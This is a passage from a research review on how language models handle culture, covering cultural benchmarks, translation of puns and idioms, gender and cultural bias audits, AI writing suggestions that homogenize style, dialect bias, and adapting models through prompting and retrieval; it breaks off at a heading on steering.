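Some of the scores look unreliable, however. Qwen2.5 32B scored 58.6 percent on Chinese culture when tested in Chinese, while the smaller 14B version scored 87.1 percent. This gap seems more likely to come from a problem with the format of the larger model's answers than from a lack of knowledge. If DeepSeek-V3 had the same problem in Chinese, the large benefit of reasoning there could be partly an artefact.

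### Translating jokes, idioms and holidays

Translation is a demanding test of cultural knowledge, because a model has to work out what effect a phrase has on its original readers and find one that has the same effect on new readers. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate five marketing emails for readers in particular countries, for example into Swahili for Kenya. The emails were based on real ones from 2012 to 2020. The title comes from a cheese shop's Valentine's Day email with the subject line "Will you brie mine?", which models often translated as "be my cheese".

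Five native speakers of each of 15 languages rated the translations from 0 to 3. They also rated 25 words and phrases separately, which produced 13,125 ratings. Whole emails averaged 1.68. GPT-5 scored highest (2.10), followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (1.97) and Mistral Medium 3.1 (1.84), but the differences among these three were not statistically significant. Aya Expanse 8B, a much smaller model, averaged 1.09 overall and only 0.16 in Swahili.

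| Type of phrase | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Holidays | Labor Day | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts | Koozies (sleeves that keep drinks cold) | 2.19 |
| Idioms | The cat's pajamas | 1.65 |
| Puns | This collection has us feline good | 1.45 |

Models also left idioms in English more often than other kinds of phrases. The raters skipped these cases, so the averages for idioms cover only those the models tried to translate. The emails contained four puns and four idioms, and scores varied much more between phrases than between raters, so a different set of puns and idioms could give quite different averages.

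A faithful translation may still be wrong for its readers. The Labor Day email advertises swimwear in late summer, when Americans celebrate the holiday, but Mexicans and Brazilians celebrate theirs on 1 May. Even if the holiday's name were translated accurately, the advertisement would confuse them, and a human marketer would probably choose a different occasion.

Raters disagreed considerably, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 for the phrases overall and only 0.31 for puns. Automatic scoring would be cheaper, but Van Doren and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the usual metrics miss errors of tone and cultural meaning. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) proposes using short notes on culturally loaded phrases, such as code words based on similar sounds, to train a model as a judge. The model receives these notes only during training.

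### When names and wording look like cultural knowledge

If a model writes a story in French about a lawyer called Monsieur Léon and one in Chinese about a teacher called Grandma Li, the stories may look culturally different only because of the names. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audits how much difference remains without such cues. It covers 89,253 outputs in English, French and Chinese from 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-4. The models either completed a sentence about one of 18 occupations with a gendered word, or wrote a story or news article about one of them.

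The researchers first measured gender bias with two scores for each occupation:

Stereotype = P(stereotypical gender) − P(opposite gender)

Balance = P(female) − P(male)

If 40 out of 50 texts about an occupation associated with women have a female main character and 10 have a male one, the stereotype score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In English, models scored 0.5 to 0.8 when they completed sentences but only 0.1 to 0.4 in stories. In news articles the score was close to 0, because models made most characters women whatever the job. In French stories, most characters were men. In Chinese, scores were moderate to high and similar across the three tasks. The combination of language and task had the largest effect, so we can infer little about a model's Chinese stories from a low stereotype score on English sentences.

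Feng and colleagues then tested how well a character's gender could be predicted without direct clues. They trained a simple classifier on numerical representations of the text and measured its performance with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the full text, AUC was close to 1 in every language. After they deleted names and gendered words, it fell to between 0.63 and 0.77 in English and Chinese but stayed at 0.96 or above in French, probably because French adjectives and participles still reveal gender. Auditors who compared the three languages without considering grammar could mistake this for a difference in attitudes.

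For the cultural part of the audit, a model picked out "markers", meaning specific people, places, foods, festivals or ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated from 1 to 7 how relevant each was to an English-, French- and Chinese-speaking context. The self-context advantage of a text is

A = r_self − (r_other1 + r_other2) / 2,

where r_self is the average relevance of its markers to the context of the language it was written in, and the other two terms are their relevance to the remaining contexts. If the markers in a Chinese story score 7 for the Chinese context and 2 for each of the others, A is 5. The average was positive for every language and type of text, from 2.42 for English stories to 4.78 for French news. On this evidence alone, the models seem to adapt their content well.

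The next step was to test whether a classifier could tell which language each marker came from, first in its original wording, then in English translation, and finally with any names replaced by "entity".

| Version of the marker | Illustration | Correct language |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Monsieur Léon | 99.1% |
| English translation | Mr. Léon | 72.1% |
| Translation without names | Mr. entity | 55.8% |
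| Guessing | | 33.3% |

The original wording reveals the language, so the 99.1 percent result doesn't measure culture. Most of the advantage over guessing disappeared without the wording and the names. A researcher who stopped at the first row, or who only counted local names, could mistake a model's ability to write in French for cultural understanding.

The remaining 55.8 percent is still well above chance, and it may understate the real differences. The software also masked places, organisations and events, such as Beijing, the Sorbonne and Thanksgiving. Choosing these names appropriately takes some cultural knowledge, so the last step removes some real content along with the shortcuts. Feng and colleagues also translated the markers separately, not the whole stories, so they could not detect differences in plot or in how characters treat one another.

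The human checks support the choice of markers more strongly than they support the relevance scores. People endorsed 80 percent of the markers the system included. On relevance, agreement between the model and human raters was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect, but the raters' agreement with one another was also low, at 0.38. Raters judged relevance only to their own context, so the comparison with the other two contexts depends on Claude.

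Perhaps the most telling result is that only 6.6 percent of the stories and articles contained a marker that passed the filter. The system may have missed some, but the figure resembles Li and colleagues' finding that OLMo-7B mostly described people from every culture as eating chicken and wearing T-shirts.

### What critics say the tests leave out

AlKhamissi and colleagues identify six common flaws in cultural benchmarks. Researchers rely on websites whose users are mostly Western and urban, treat countries as cultures, and let a few annotators stand for a whole group. They also reduce moral judgment to rating scales, treat the majority's answer as the truth, and remove the situation that gives a custom its meaning. NormAd, for example, has one correct verdict for each scenario, although people in the same country may disagree. BBQ tests for stereotypes without including any of the social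 history behind them.

AlKhamissi and colleagues list BLEnD among the benchmarks with a platform bias, but its questions and answers came from local people rather than Reddit or Wikipedia. Recruiting many of them through an online platform does favour people who are comfortable online. The criticism about annotators applies more strongly to BLEnD, because five people can't represent Ethiopia.

Oh and colleagues argue more broadly that cultural tests treat culture as trivia, while supposedly neutral tests overlook it. A Korean email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season or the weather. A model that goes straight to the point would do well on an ordinary test of email writing but seem abrupt to the recipient. Similarly, opening a reply with "Good question!" is friendly in English but can sound awkward in Korean, and a test of facts about Korea would not detect either problem.

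The criticism is persuasive, though acting on it makes evaluation much harder. A researcher can check a fact about a festival in seconds, whereas judging an email requires finding several Korean office workers, who may disagree. Factual tests are still worth having, since a model that doesn't know a custom can't follow it, but they are a poor substitute for testing the tasks people use models for.

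Many countries lack even simple tests. In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) used language models to find and classify 13,462 datasets in the main archive of NLP papers, recording which countries' people or texts each one represents. They paired each of 197 countries with each of 30 types of task, such as translation or question answering, and found no dataset for 79.2 percent of the pairs. Thirty-nine countries had no datasets. The United States, China, India, Britain and Germany together accounted for 36 percent of the links between datasets and countries.

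These figures describe documented coverage, because only 18 percent of the datasets clearly stated which country they represented. Including less certain cases lowered the share of empty pairings only to 75 percent, but some suitable data surely exists outside the archive or without a country label. Nwatu and colleagues also found that 39 of the 62 countries with enough data had most of their datasets from institutions abroad, so the people deciding what to ask about a country often work elsewhere.

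### Designing better tests

The first remedy is to let people from a community choose the questions as well as supply the answers. AlKhamissi and colleagues want social scientists to co-lead such projects, and Oh and colleagues recommend designing the tasks with the communities concerned. A test about weddings in Singapore would then need Malay, Indian and Chinese writers of different ages, since younger people may care less about unlucky numbers. A shared set of questions like BLEnD's would allow comparisons between groups, and a local set like IndQA's would cover what the shared one misses. Researchers should report the scores on the two sets separately.

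Each question also needs controls that change one thing at a time. Asking it in English and in the local language helps separate missing knowledge from weak language skills. Asking it with and without answer options shows how much the options help. Comparing versions that name the user's country, only hint at it or leave it out would test whether a model takes culture into account unprompted. For free text, researchers can translate the output and mask the names, as Feng and colleagues did, and report the result at each step. They should also keep some questions unpublished, so that later models can't be trained on them.

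Researchers should keep disagreement among raters in the data. BLEnD gives an answer full marks even if only one person in five gave it. If three people say dinner is at 20:00 and two say 21:00, researchers could instead give 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. That rule still rewards a model for always giving the majority answer, so it would be better to sample many answers from the model and compare their distribution with that of people's answers. Scoring another local person on the same questions would also show how well anyone could be expected to do.

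Averages across groups need similar care, and comparisons of ratings between countries need even more. Oh and colleagues cite evidence that Chinese and Japanese raters favour the middle of a scale, while Americans readily give high scores. In *Be My Cheese?*, each rater scored all seven models, so such habits affect every model alike. But different people rated each language, so Mandarin's lead over Swahili may partly reflect how the two groups use the scale.

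GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5 percent on BLEnD's short-answer questions, but its scores ranged from 31.2 percent in Moroccan Arabic to 85.2 percent in Singaporean English. With 500 questions for each, the margin of error is at most about 4 points. Even one country may need several scores, since the same model scored 80.8 percent in Mandarin, 76.6 percent in Malay and 65.2 percent in Tamil on the questions for Singapore. The model may be weaker in Tamil, or it may have less information about Tamil Singaporeans. Asking the Tamil speakers' questions again in English would help distinguish between these explanations.

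## What cultural mismatch does to the people who use these systems

Cultural mismatch can harm people in at least four ways. They may get worse service than other users, come under pressure to write in someone else's style, be judged unfairly for how they speak or write, or see their culture reduced to a stereotype. Researchers have demonstrated parts of each harm, mostly in short experiments, but the largest claims, about whole languages and cultures, are still predictions.

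### Poorer service

The clearest evidence that models serve some people less well is that their accuracy varies by place. GPT-4.1, for example, scores much lower on everyday questions about Morocco than on those about France. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, attributes such gaps to the mix of languages on the web. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers and little text online. *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nigerian Pidgin has about 120 million speakers, but that people seldom wrote it until recently. The World Bank infers that models serve these people less well by comparing numbers of speakers with numbers of web pages, but it does not measure the service itself.

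*AI tools must be adapted to local languages, institutions to work effectively* (Olawoyin and Idowu, 2026) reports that the bank also thinks developing economies have more to gain from AI than richer ones. If that forecast is right, poor language support would do the most harm in developing economies.

Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) surveyed 81 people from more than 22 countries about their experience with AI. About 83 percent had a primary language other than English. Of these, 89.5 percent, or roughly 60 people, said they switched to another language when using AI, usually English, mainly because they expected better answers. Sixty-three percent of respondents said AI had violated their cultural norms at least once, and 38 percent rated its understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10. One person in Egypt asked in English about the average cost of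 a wedding and received estimates that had little to do with prices there. Another, writing in a Croatian dialect, could not find out whether tram 11 was running, although English questions about a Toronto line worked even when they used the line's nicknames.

The survey is better evidence of what problems people have than of how common those problems are. Cohere, which sells multilingual models, recruited volunteers through social media and research contacts, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Half worked in technology or engineering and most were fluent in English, so the survey largely missed people who cannot switch to English. Cohere reports that 67 percent moderately or strongly agreed that AI would marginalise their culture further or reduce it to stereotypes. This figure includes everyone who chose 3 on a five-point scale, and it measures how many respondents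 feared these effects, not whether they have occurred.

Safety training tends to be weaker in low-resource languages, so a model may give harmful answers in them that it would refuse to give in English.

### An experiment with Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the best-known test of stylistic pressure. The study recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. As they typed, 36 randomly chosen Indians and 29 randomly chosen Americans received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, while the others wrote without suggestions. Each suggestion appeared in grey after the cursor, and participants could accept it by pressing Tab.

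Each participant wrote four texts of at least 50 words in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday. The researchers included the fourth, an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, to bring out values that people do not state openly.

| Average per task | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the final text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |
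| Share of suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Tasks with at least one edited suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Writing time without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Writing time with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

Indians relied on the suggestions more than Americans did. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.27, which means that if one Indian and one American text were chosen at random, the Indian text would be 27 percentage points more likely than the American one to contain the larger share of AI writing. The difference in editing is much less certain. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled their data, each percentage varied by 4 to 5 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

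The paper's table does not support the abstract's further claim that Americans gained more efficiency. Suggestions cut writing time by 35 percent for Indians and 30 percent for Americans, which was not a significant difference. Americans scored higher only when the researchers divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. That calculation gives a lower result to anyone who accepts more suggestions, even if each one saves the same amount of time.

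The evidence on style is stronger. The researchers converted each text into an embedding of 3,072 numbers and compared texts on the same topic by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. To find out who had moved, the researchers gave only one side the benefit of AI. Indian texts written with suggestions were closer to unaided American texts by 0.22 standard deviations. American texts written with suggestions moved towards unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the significance tests make them look more certain than they are, because they treat 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them.

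Similarity scores can also mislead because some embeddings make longer texts look more alike whatever their content, as Liu and Shu (2026) showed in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. This effect is unlikely to explain the Indian and American results, since the texts were of similar length in all groups. Liu and Shu's review also included 14 studies that compared groups at one point in time using embeddings from a commercial service or a model trained to compare sentences, and they rated none of these as at risk from the effect.

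Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell whether an Indian or an American had written a text. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 percent without suggestions to 83.5 percent with them. On the leave requests alone, it fell from 82.9 to 60.0 percent, barely better than the 55 percent it would get by always choosing the larger group. These emails don't mention festivals or dishes, so the suggestions must have changed more than what people wrote about. Indian texts also came to use as wide a variety of words as American ones. Corrected grammar does not seem to be the main reason the two groups' writing became more alike, since errors fell by similar amounts in both.

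The suggestions may also have changed what people chose to write about. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi. No Indian who wrote without suggestions chose sushi as a favourite, but three who had them did. Without suggestions, 54 percent of Indians wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 44 percent with them. With so few participants, neither difference is strong evidence of an effect.

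### Later experiments on style

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment for 149 new participants, still with GPT-4o. AI suggestions again made up much more of Indians' text (44 percent) than of Americans' (18 percent). Because everyone received suggestions, the experiment could not test whether AI had made the two groups' writing more alike. Some participants first saw a chart of how GPT-4o had answered 15 questions from the World Values Survey. Among those who saw it before anything else about values, the AI's share of the text was 24 percent, compared with 36 percent among people who saw no chart.

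*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by asking 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a boss in their own language. Participants wrote the first alone. For the other two, they could edit a complete draft, one direct in style and one indirect. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the drafts. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and softened requests. Japanese participants used more of these than Americans when they wrote alone. The table shows how the number of markers per 100 words changed in each group when participants used a draft.

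| | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups changed most when the draft clashed with their own culture's style, so the pressure is not only from Western models on everyone else. Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts have more influence, but simple acceptance would produce the same pattern. If people keep a share r of a draft with style score D, and their own style scores B, the change is roughly

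r(D − B).

Participants kept so much of the drafts that AI wording made up about 91 percent of the final emails. How much their writing style changed therefore depended almost entirely on how far the draft was from their usual style. People seem to accept nearly any competent draft, so a model's default style is important.

The experiment probably exaggerates the mismatch in ordinary use. Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts that differed most and translated them where necessary. When they prompted the models in Japanese, the drafts averaged 10.5 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.8 in English, so a Japanese employee would usually start from a more suitable draft. Participants also never sent the emails, and they might have edited more carefully if a real boss were going to read them.

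Models can also remove traces of a writer's background when they rewrite finished text. SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) describes a study by Navneet, Chandra and Zhang of how often models remove politeness conventions, idioms and other markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Across 22,350 outputs, the models erased an average of 10 percent of the markers, ranging from 3.5 percent for Qwen3-8B to 20.5 percent for Mistral-7B, both small open models. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite academic abstracts, which weakened the traces of the writers' native languages. They call the result an upper bound because one model rewrote every abstract in full, while academics use such tools more selectively in practice.

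### Misjudging people by their speech or writing

A writer who resists this pressure may face a different problem if software judges the text. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba used a method called matched-guise probing, giving GPT-4 four news texts, each in a Nigerian English and a Standard English version. The two versions differ only in the variety of English, so any difference in GPT-4's judgments should reflect the variety.

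In a small case study of four pairs of texts, GPT-4 rated the Nigerian English versions as less professional than the Standard English ones and described local features as "informalities" or "errors". When it rewrote the Nigerian versions, it replaced these features with forms from outside Nigeria. It was also less confident about the sentiment of these versions and failed to recognise some local names. Nigerian newsreaders use this variety as a professional standard, so GPT-4 was marking accepted usage as wrong. The sample is too small to rule out chance, since a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125 even if GPT-4 had rated the Standard English version higher in all four pairs. The model also dates from 2023, and newer models may judge differently.

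Vanguard's *Nigerian journalism at the crossroads* (2025), an opinion article, warns that news in a foreign-sounding style could alienate Nigerian readers. That is plausible, but neither the article nor Agbeleoba's experiment measured readers' reactions.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study of interviews and tests in which Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than British and American ones, even though everyone read the same script. It is unknown how many people have lost a job or failed a test because of such differences.

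Moderation software could make the same kind of mistake with social media posts. It might remove a friendly insult because it looks like abuse in another variety of the language, or miss a real threat in local slang. A platform that first guesses a post's language could also send Uzbek with some Russian in it to a filter for Hausa. These errors are predictions from how such systems work, since none of the dialect and accent studies described here tested moderation decisions. To demonstrate the harm, researchers would need to have local speakers judge a sample of posts, including ones the software had left online, and then compare error rates between varieties.

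### Stereotyped portrayal

Tests such as BBQ measure whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions, but a model's writing suggestions can also introduce stereotypes into what people write about their own lives. Agarwal and colleagues compared what Indians wrote about the same subjects with and without suggestions from GPT-4o. One person who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps, but GPT-4o supplied much of the rest, including family gatherings, gifts, and "happiness and warmth". A text about biryani written without suggestions mentioned the Malabar style and a date chutney, while one written with them praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

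The assisted texts contain nothing false, but they describe Indian life as an outsider might, with details that would suit almost any festival or a restaurant menu. OLMo-7B's descriptions of people were similarly generic, though the assisted texts appear under Indian writers' names.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for style, because Agarwal and colleagues gave examples of the pattern but did not report how common it was. Different people wrote the texts in each pair, and some Indians would call biryani rich and aromatic without help. Gao and colleagues found similarly generic writing, such as a description of Diwali as "enjoying traditional foods and spending time with family", but had no unaided texts for comparison.

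### Vocabulary change in 34 languages

If AI changes individual texts, the effect might eventually appear in published writing. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for it in online news. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, and compared its endings with the real ones. For each word w, the log prevalence ratio is

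LPR(w) = log(ℓ_M / ℓ_H),

where ℓ_M and ℓ_H are the shares of the model's and the human endings that contain the word within their first 12 tokens, with a small adjustment to avoid dividing by zero. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones, which gives a ratio of 5.75. Verbs with similar meanings were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

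Juzek then tracked the 20 most overused words in each language. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, their frequency in the news rose by an average of 15.1 percent, while the frequency of comparison words fell by 4.5 percent. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency rose by 89 percent in Romanian and 71 percent in German, but fell by 33 percent in Persian and 30 percent in Japanese.

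The comparison of endings is good evidence that GPT models favour similar ideas in many languages. The change in the news is harder to attribute to AI. The corpus contains shuffled sentences with no record of their source, so a change in the mix of websites can't be ruled out. Even if AI is responsible, the data don't show whether journalists used assistants, websites published automated articles, or people picked up words they had read.

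The choice of words to study creates another difficulty. If a word was unusually rare in 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic dominated the news, a model trained on text from many years would seem to overuse it, and its frequency would later return to normal without any influence from AI. Longer records make this less likely for some words. In ten languages with data going back to 2012, the frequency of selected words for emphasis, importance and care was fairly stable until 2021 and rose markedly after 2022. Juzek avoids strong causal claims and cautions that the results don't mean that languages are already becoming more alike.

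Liu and Shu give another reason to be cautious about claims that online writing has converged since ChatGPT's release. An earlier study by Liu had found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81 percent of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained. When they controlled for length, the difference disappeared. They studied English-language forums, so their result does not rule out convergence between cultures, but it shows that a change in the length of texts can easily be mistaken for a change in what people say.

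### When AI-written text becomes training data

Agarwal and colleagues predict a feedback loop in which people accept Western-style suggestions and publish the results, developers train new models on the crawled text, and those models make even more Western suggestions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research on a related effect called cultural "lock-in", in which models' outputs reinforce their existing tendencies. Cohere describes a second loop, in which people who get poor answers stop using AI, so developers receive less data from their communities and later models improve less for them.

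Experiments support the first step, since people accept the suggestions and their writing changes. Some of this text must reach the web, and it would probably pass corpus filters that check length, punctuation and repetition. But none of these studies covered the whole loop, from assisted writing to a new model that contains less information about a culture.

A simple calculation shows what the outcome might depend on. Suppose that people's own writing contains 100 local details per million words and that a model reproduces 80 percent of the details in its training text. If AI writes a share f of each new corpus, and the last corpus had d details per million words, the next will have

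100(1 − f) + 0.8 f d.

With f at 40 percent, the number falls to 92 in the next corpus and eventually settles at about 88. With f at 80 percent, it settles at about 56. Local detail would therefore decline but not disappear, as long as people's unaided writing stayed the same. If using AI changed that writing too, the 100 would also fall and the loss would be greater. Sakai and colleagues could not test for this because each participant took part in only one session.

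## Adapting a finished model with prompts, retrieval and steering

Few organisations can afford to retrain a large model, but almost anyone who builds on one can change how it answers. The cheapest method is adding an instruction to the prompt, and Chakraborty and colleagues found over 70 papers proposing prompt-based systems. Retrieval looks up relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. Steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while generating text, so it requires access to the weights. All three methods need some indication of which culture is relevant to the user.

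### Naming a country

Cultural prompting, as *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) defines it, changes the culture a model expresses through the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. Tao and colleagues, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested the method on five GPT models released between 2020 and 2024. They used ten survey questions that place countries on a map with two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. Each model first answered as an "average human being", then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The table gives the average distance on the map between a model's answers and those of real populations.

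| Model | Distance without a country | Distance with the country named | Places where naming it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

For GPT-4o, naming Jordan reduced the distance from 4.10 to 0.36, but naming Finland increased it from 0.20 to 2.43. Its ordinary answers already resembled those of Finns, so there was almost no room for improvement. When prompted to answer as an average Finn, it gave answers about as far from those of real Finns as its ordinary answers were from those of the average country.

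Later tests also found that naming a country in the prompt usually helps. In Wedgwood and colleagues' 2026 audit, it brought all four models modestly closer to people's answers. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated Tao and colleagues' test on open models and found similar effects. It also used DSPy, a program that searches automatically for better prompts, to bring the models' answers closer to survey answers. The resulting prompts beat handwritten ones in most settings. This approach needs survey data for the target population, which many smaller groups lack.

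### Changing the language or the instructions

Writing the prompt in another language doesn't require stating the user's country, but it is a weak signal. Arora et al. and Wedgwood et al. found that it rarely brings a model's values closer to those of the language's speakers.

The local language may help more when the prompt also names the society. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked four models to estimate survey answers about everyday behaviour. For 16 societies, it compared English prompts with translations from the original survey. The translations reduced the models' errors by 0.02 to 0.11 points on the survey's scale. They also made the estimates differ more between societies, though still less than the real answers. To check whether these larger differences were accurate, the researchers combined four societies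 with four languages. The differences matched the survey better than those from English prompts in two models but not in the other two. Prompting in the local language can therefore make a model's estimates differ more between societies without making those differences more accurate.

A third option is to tell the model how to think about culture. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024) proposes "anthropological prompting", which gives the model guiding principles for answering as a member of a particular population. For a wedding question, the prompt might tell the model to consider the guest's age, income and relationship to the couple. This could discourage the model from treating everyone in a country alike, but it requires more information about the user and still relies on what the model already knows. AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy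 and colleagues developed the method for surveys, and a model that plays a role well in a survey may not do so in conversation. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) cites evidence that simple role-play prompts may not make emotional support culturally sensitive.

### The placebo objection

Even a detail that has nothing to do with culture can change a model's answer when it is added to a prompt. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda et al., 2024) measured this effect by adding one detail about an imagined person to each of 200 questions. Some details hinted at a culture (a country, a name, a food or a word for a relative), and others were placebos (an illness, a hobby, a programming language, a planet or a house number). With 30 details of each of these nine kinds and five wordings, each model gave 270,000 answers.

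Placebo details, such as a programming language, changed the answers of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo about as much as cultural details did. On 50 science questions, where culture should make no difference, naming India changed 7 of Llama's answers and mentioning biryani changed 14. A separate question asked whether it was acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses. Llama answered no for a learner of Java but yes for a learner of Groovy, because in the second case it assessed the sentence's grammar instead of the act.

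GPT-4 mostly behaved as it should, and in the published abstract Mukherjee and colleagues criticize only models that arbitrary details can easily sway. The experiment mainly measured how much the answers varied. Even if a country name and a house number changed the same number of answers, only the country name might move them towards those of people who live there. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found some support for this distinction in GPT-4o and Claude. Demographic details changed ratings more systematically than placebos did, although placebos sometimes caused larger changes.

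As a control, researchers should therefore compare the country prompt with a placebo of similar length and form, and check whether any improvement is specific to that country. This invented example shows how often a model's answers match people's.

| | With a house number | With "lives in Morocco" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with Moroccans | 55% | 63% | 8 points |
| Average match with people elsewhere | 52% | 58% | 6 points |

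The gain specific to Morocco is only 8 − 6 = 2 points. The rest could come from the model giving more moderate answers.

Tao and colleagues' results would be easier to interpret with such a control. GPT-4o's ordinary answers were close to those of Finland and the Netherlands and far from those of most of the world. Any prompt that moved them towards the middle of the map would have brought them closer to many countries and further from Finland. However, this cannot explain the result for Jordan, the country furthest from GPT-4o's ordinary answers. Naming a country must have provided some real information, though the average improvement probably overstates how much.

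The control should also use several cues for the same culture. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that changing the cue for the same group altered a model's answers more than changing the group under the same cue. A name or writing style conveys more than a person's background. One way to limit this problem is to change only one cultural detail in a conversation, as *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* did by swapping the shopping sites Fnac (France), Flipkart (India) and Coupang (South Korea).

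Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, in *To Generate or Discriminate?*, point out that producing an answer for a group is harder than telling groups apart. A poor answer may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a bias against the group.

### Retrieval from search to answer

Prompting can only draw on what a model has learned, whereas retrieval can give it new facts. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of retrieval in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*. One searched a collection of about 468,000 short texts on culture, and the other used Google Search.

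Take their question about the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, with the options "coffee", "lg twins", "persepolis" and "real madrid". With the collection, the system answers in four steps:

1. It turns the prompt into a search query by removing the formatting instructions and, in some versions, the answer options.
2. It converts the query into a list of numbers and finds the five texts whose numbers are most similar.
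3. In some versions, the model checks whether each text is relevant and discards those that are not.
4. It adds the remaining texts to the original question, and the model answers.

The web version uses pages from a search engine instead of the collection. Without retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose Real Madrid, perhaps because the club is common in writing about sport. With web search, it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee club. Some versions using the collection also answered correctly, although none of the retrieved texts mentioned the club. A general text about sport in Ethiopia may have been enough to steer the model away from foreign teams. In such cases, retrieval works like a prompt and helps the model use information from its training.

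Gemini scored 60.3 percent on all of BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia without retrieval, 62.9 percent with the best version of the collection and 74.2 percent with web search. Search also improved its results on NormAd. The collection had mixed effects across the three models tested, partly because it lacked many relevant facts. Some texts matched the country but not the situation, or the reverse. About a quarter of the entries from CultureBank, one of the collection's sources, concerned the United States.

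The gain in factual accuracy came with more stereotyping. One question in another test described someone as "a fighter" and offered four nationalities. The correct response was to express uncertainty, since the description doesn't indicate where the person is from. On such questions, Gemini chose the stereotypical nationality considerably more often with web search than without it, possibly because the search results made the stereotype look like evidence.

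However, with one version of the collection, the three models on average avoided stereotypes better than they did without retrieval. The collection included thousands of sentences that explicitly call a belief a stereotype, which may have made the models less likely to rely on such beliefs. The source and framing of a retrieved text therefore matter as well as its subject, as with the state media articles described earlier.

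Retrieval also did not make stories seem more culturally informed. Ninety people from ten countries rated stories set in their own country, and their ratings did not differ significantly between Gemini's ordinary stories and those it wrote with either kind of retrieval. The test was large enough to detect a modest effect. Some retrieved details made stories more specific, but with web search Gemini sometimes summarised information instead of telling a story. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture differs from writing like someone who has lived in it. They tested only small models, in English, but the leading short-answer system in the 2026 BLEnD competition also used retrieval and only matched GPT-4.1 given a simple prompt.

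### How steering works

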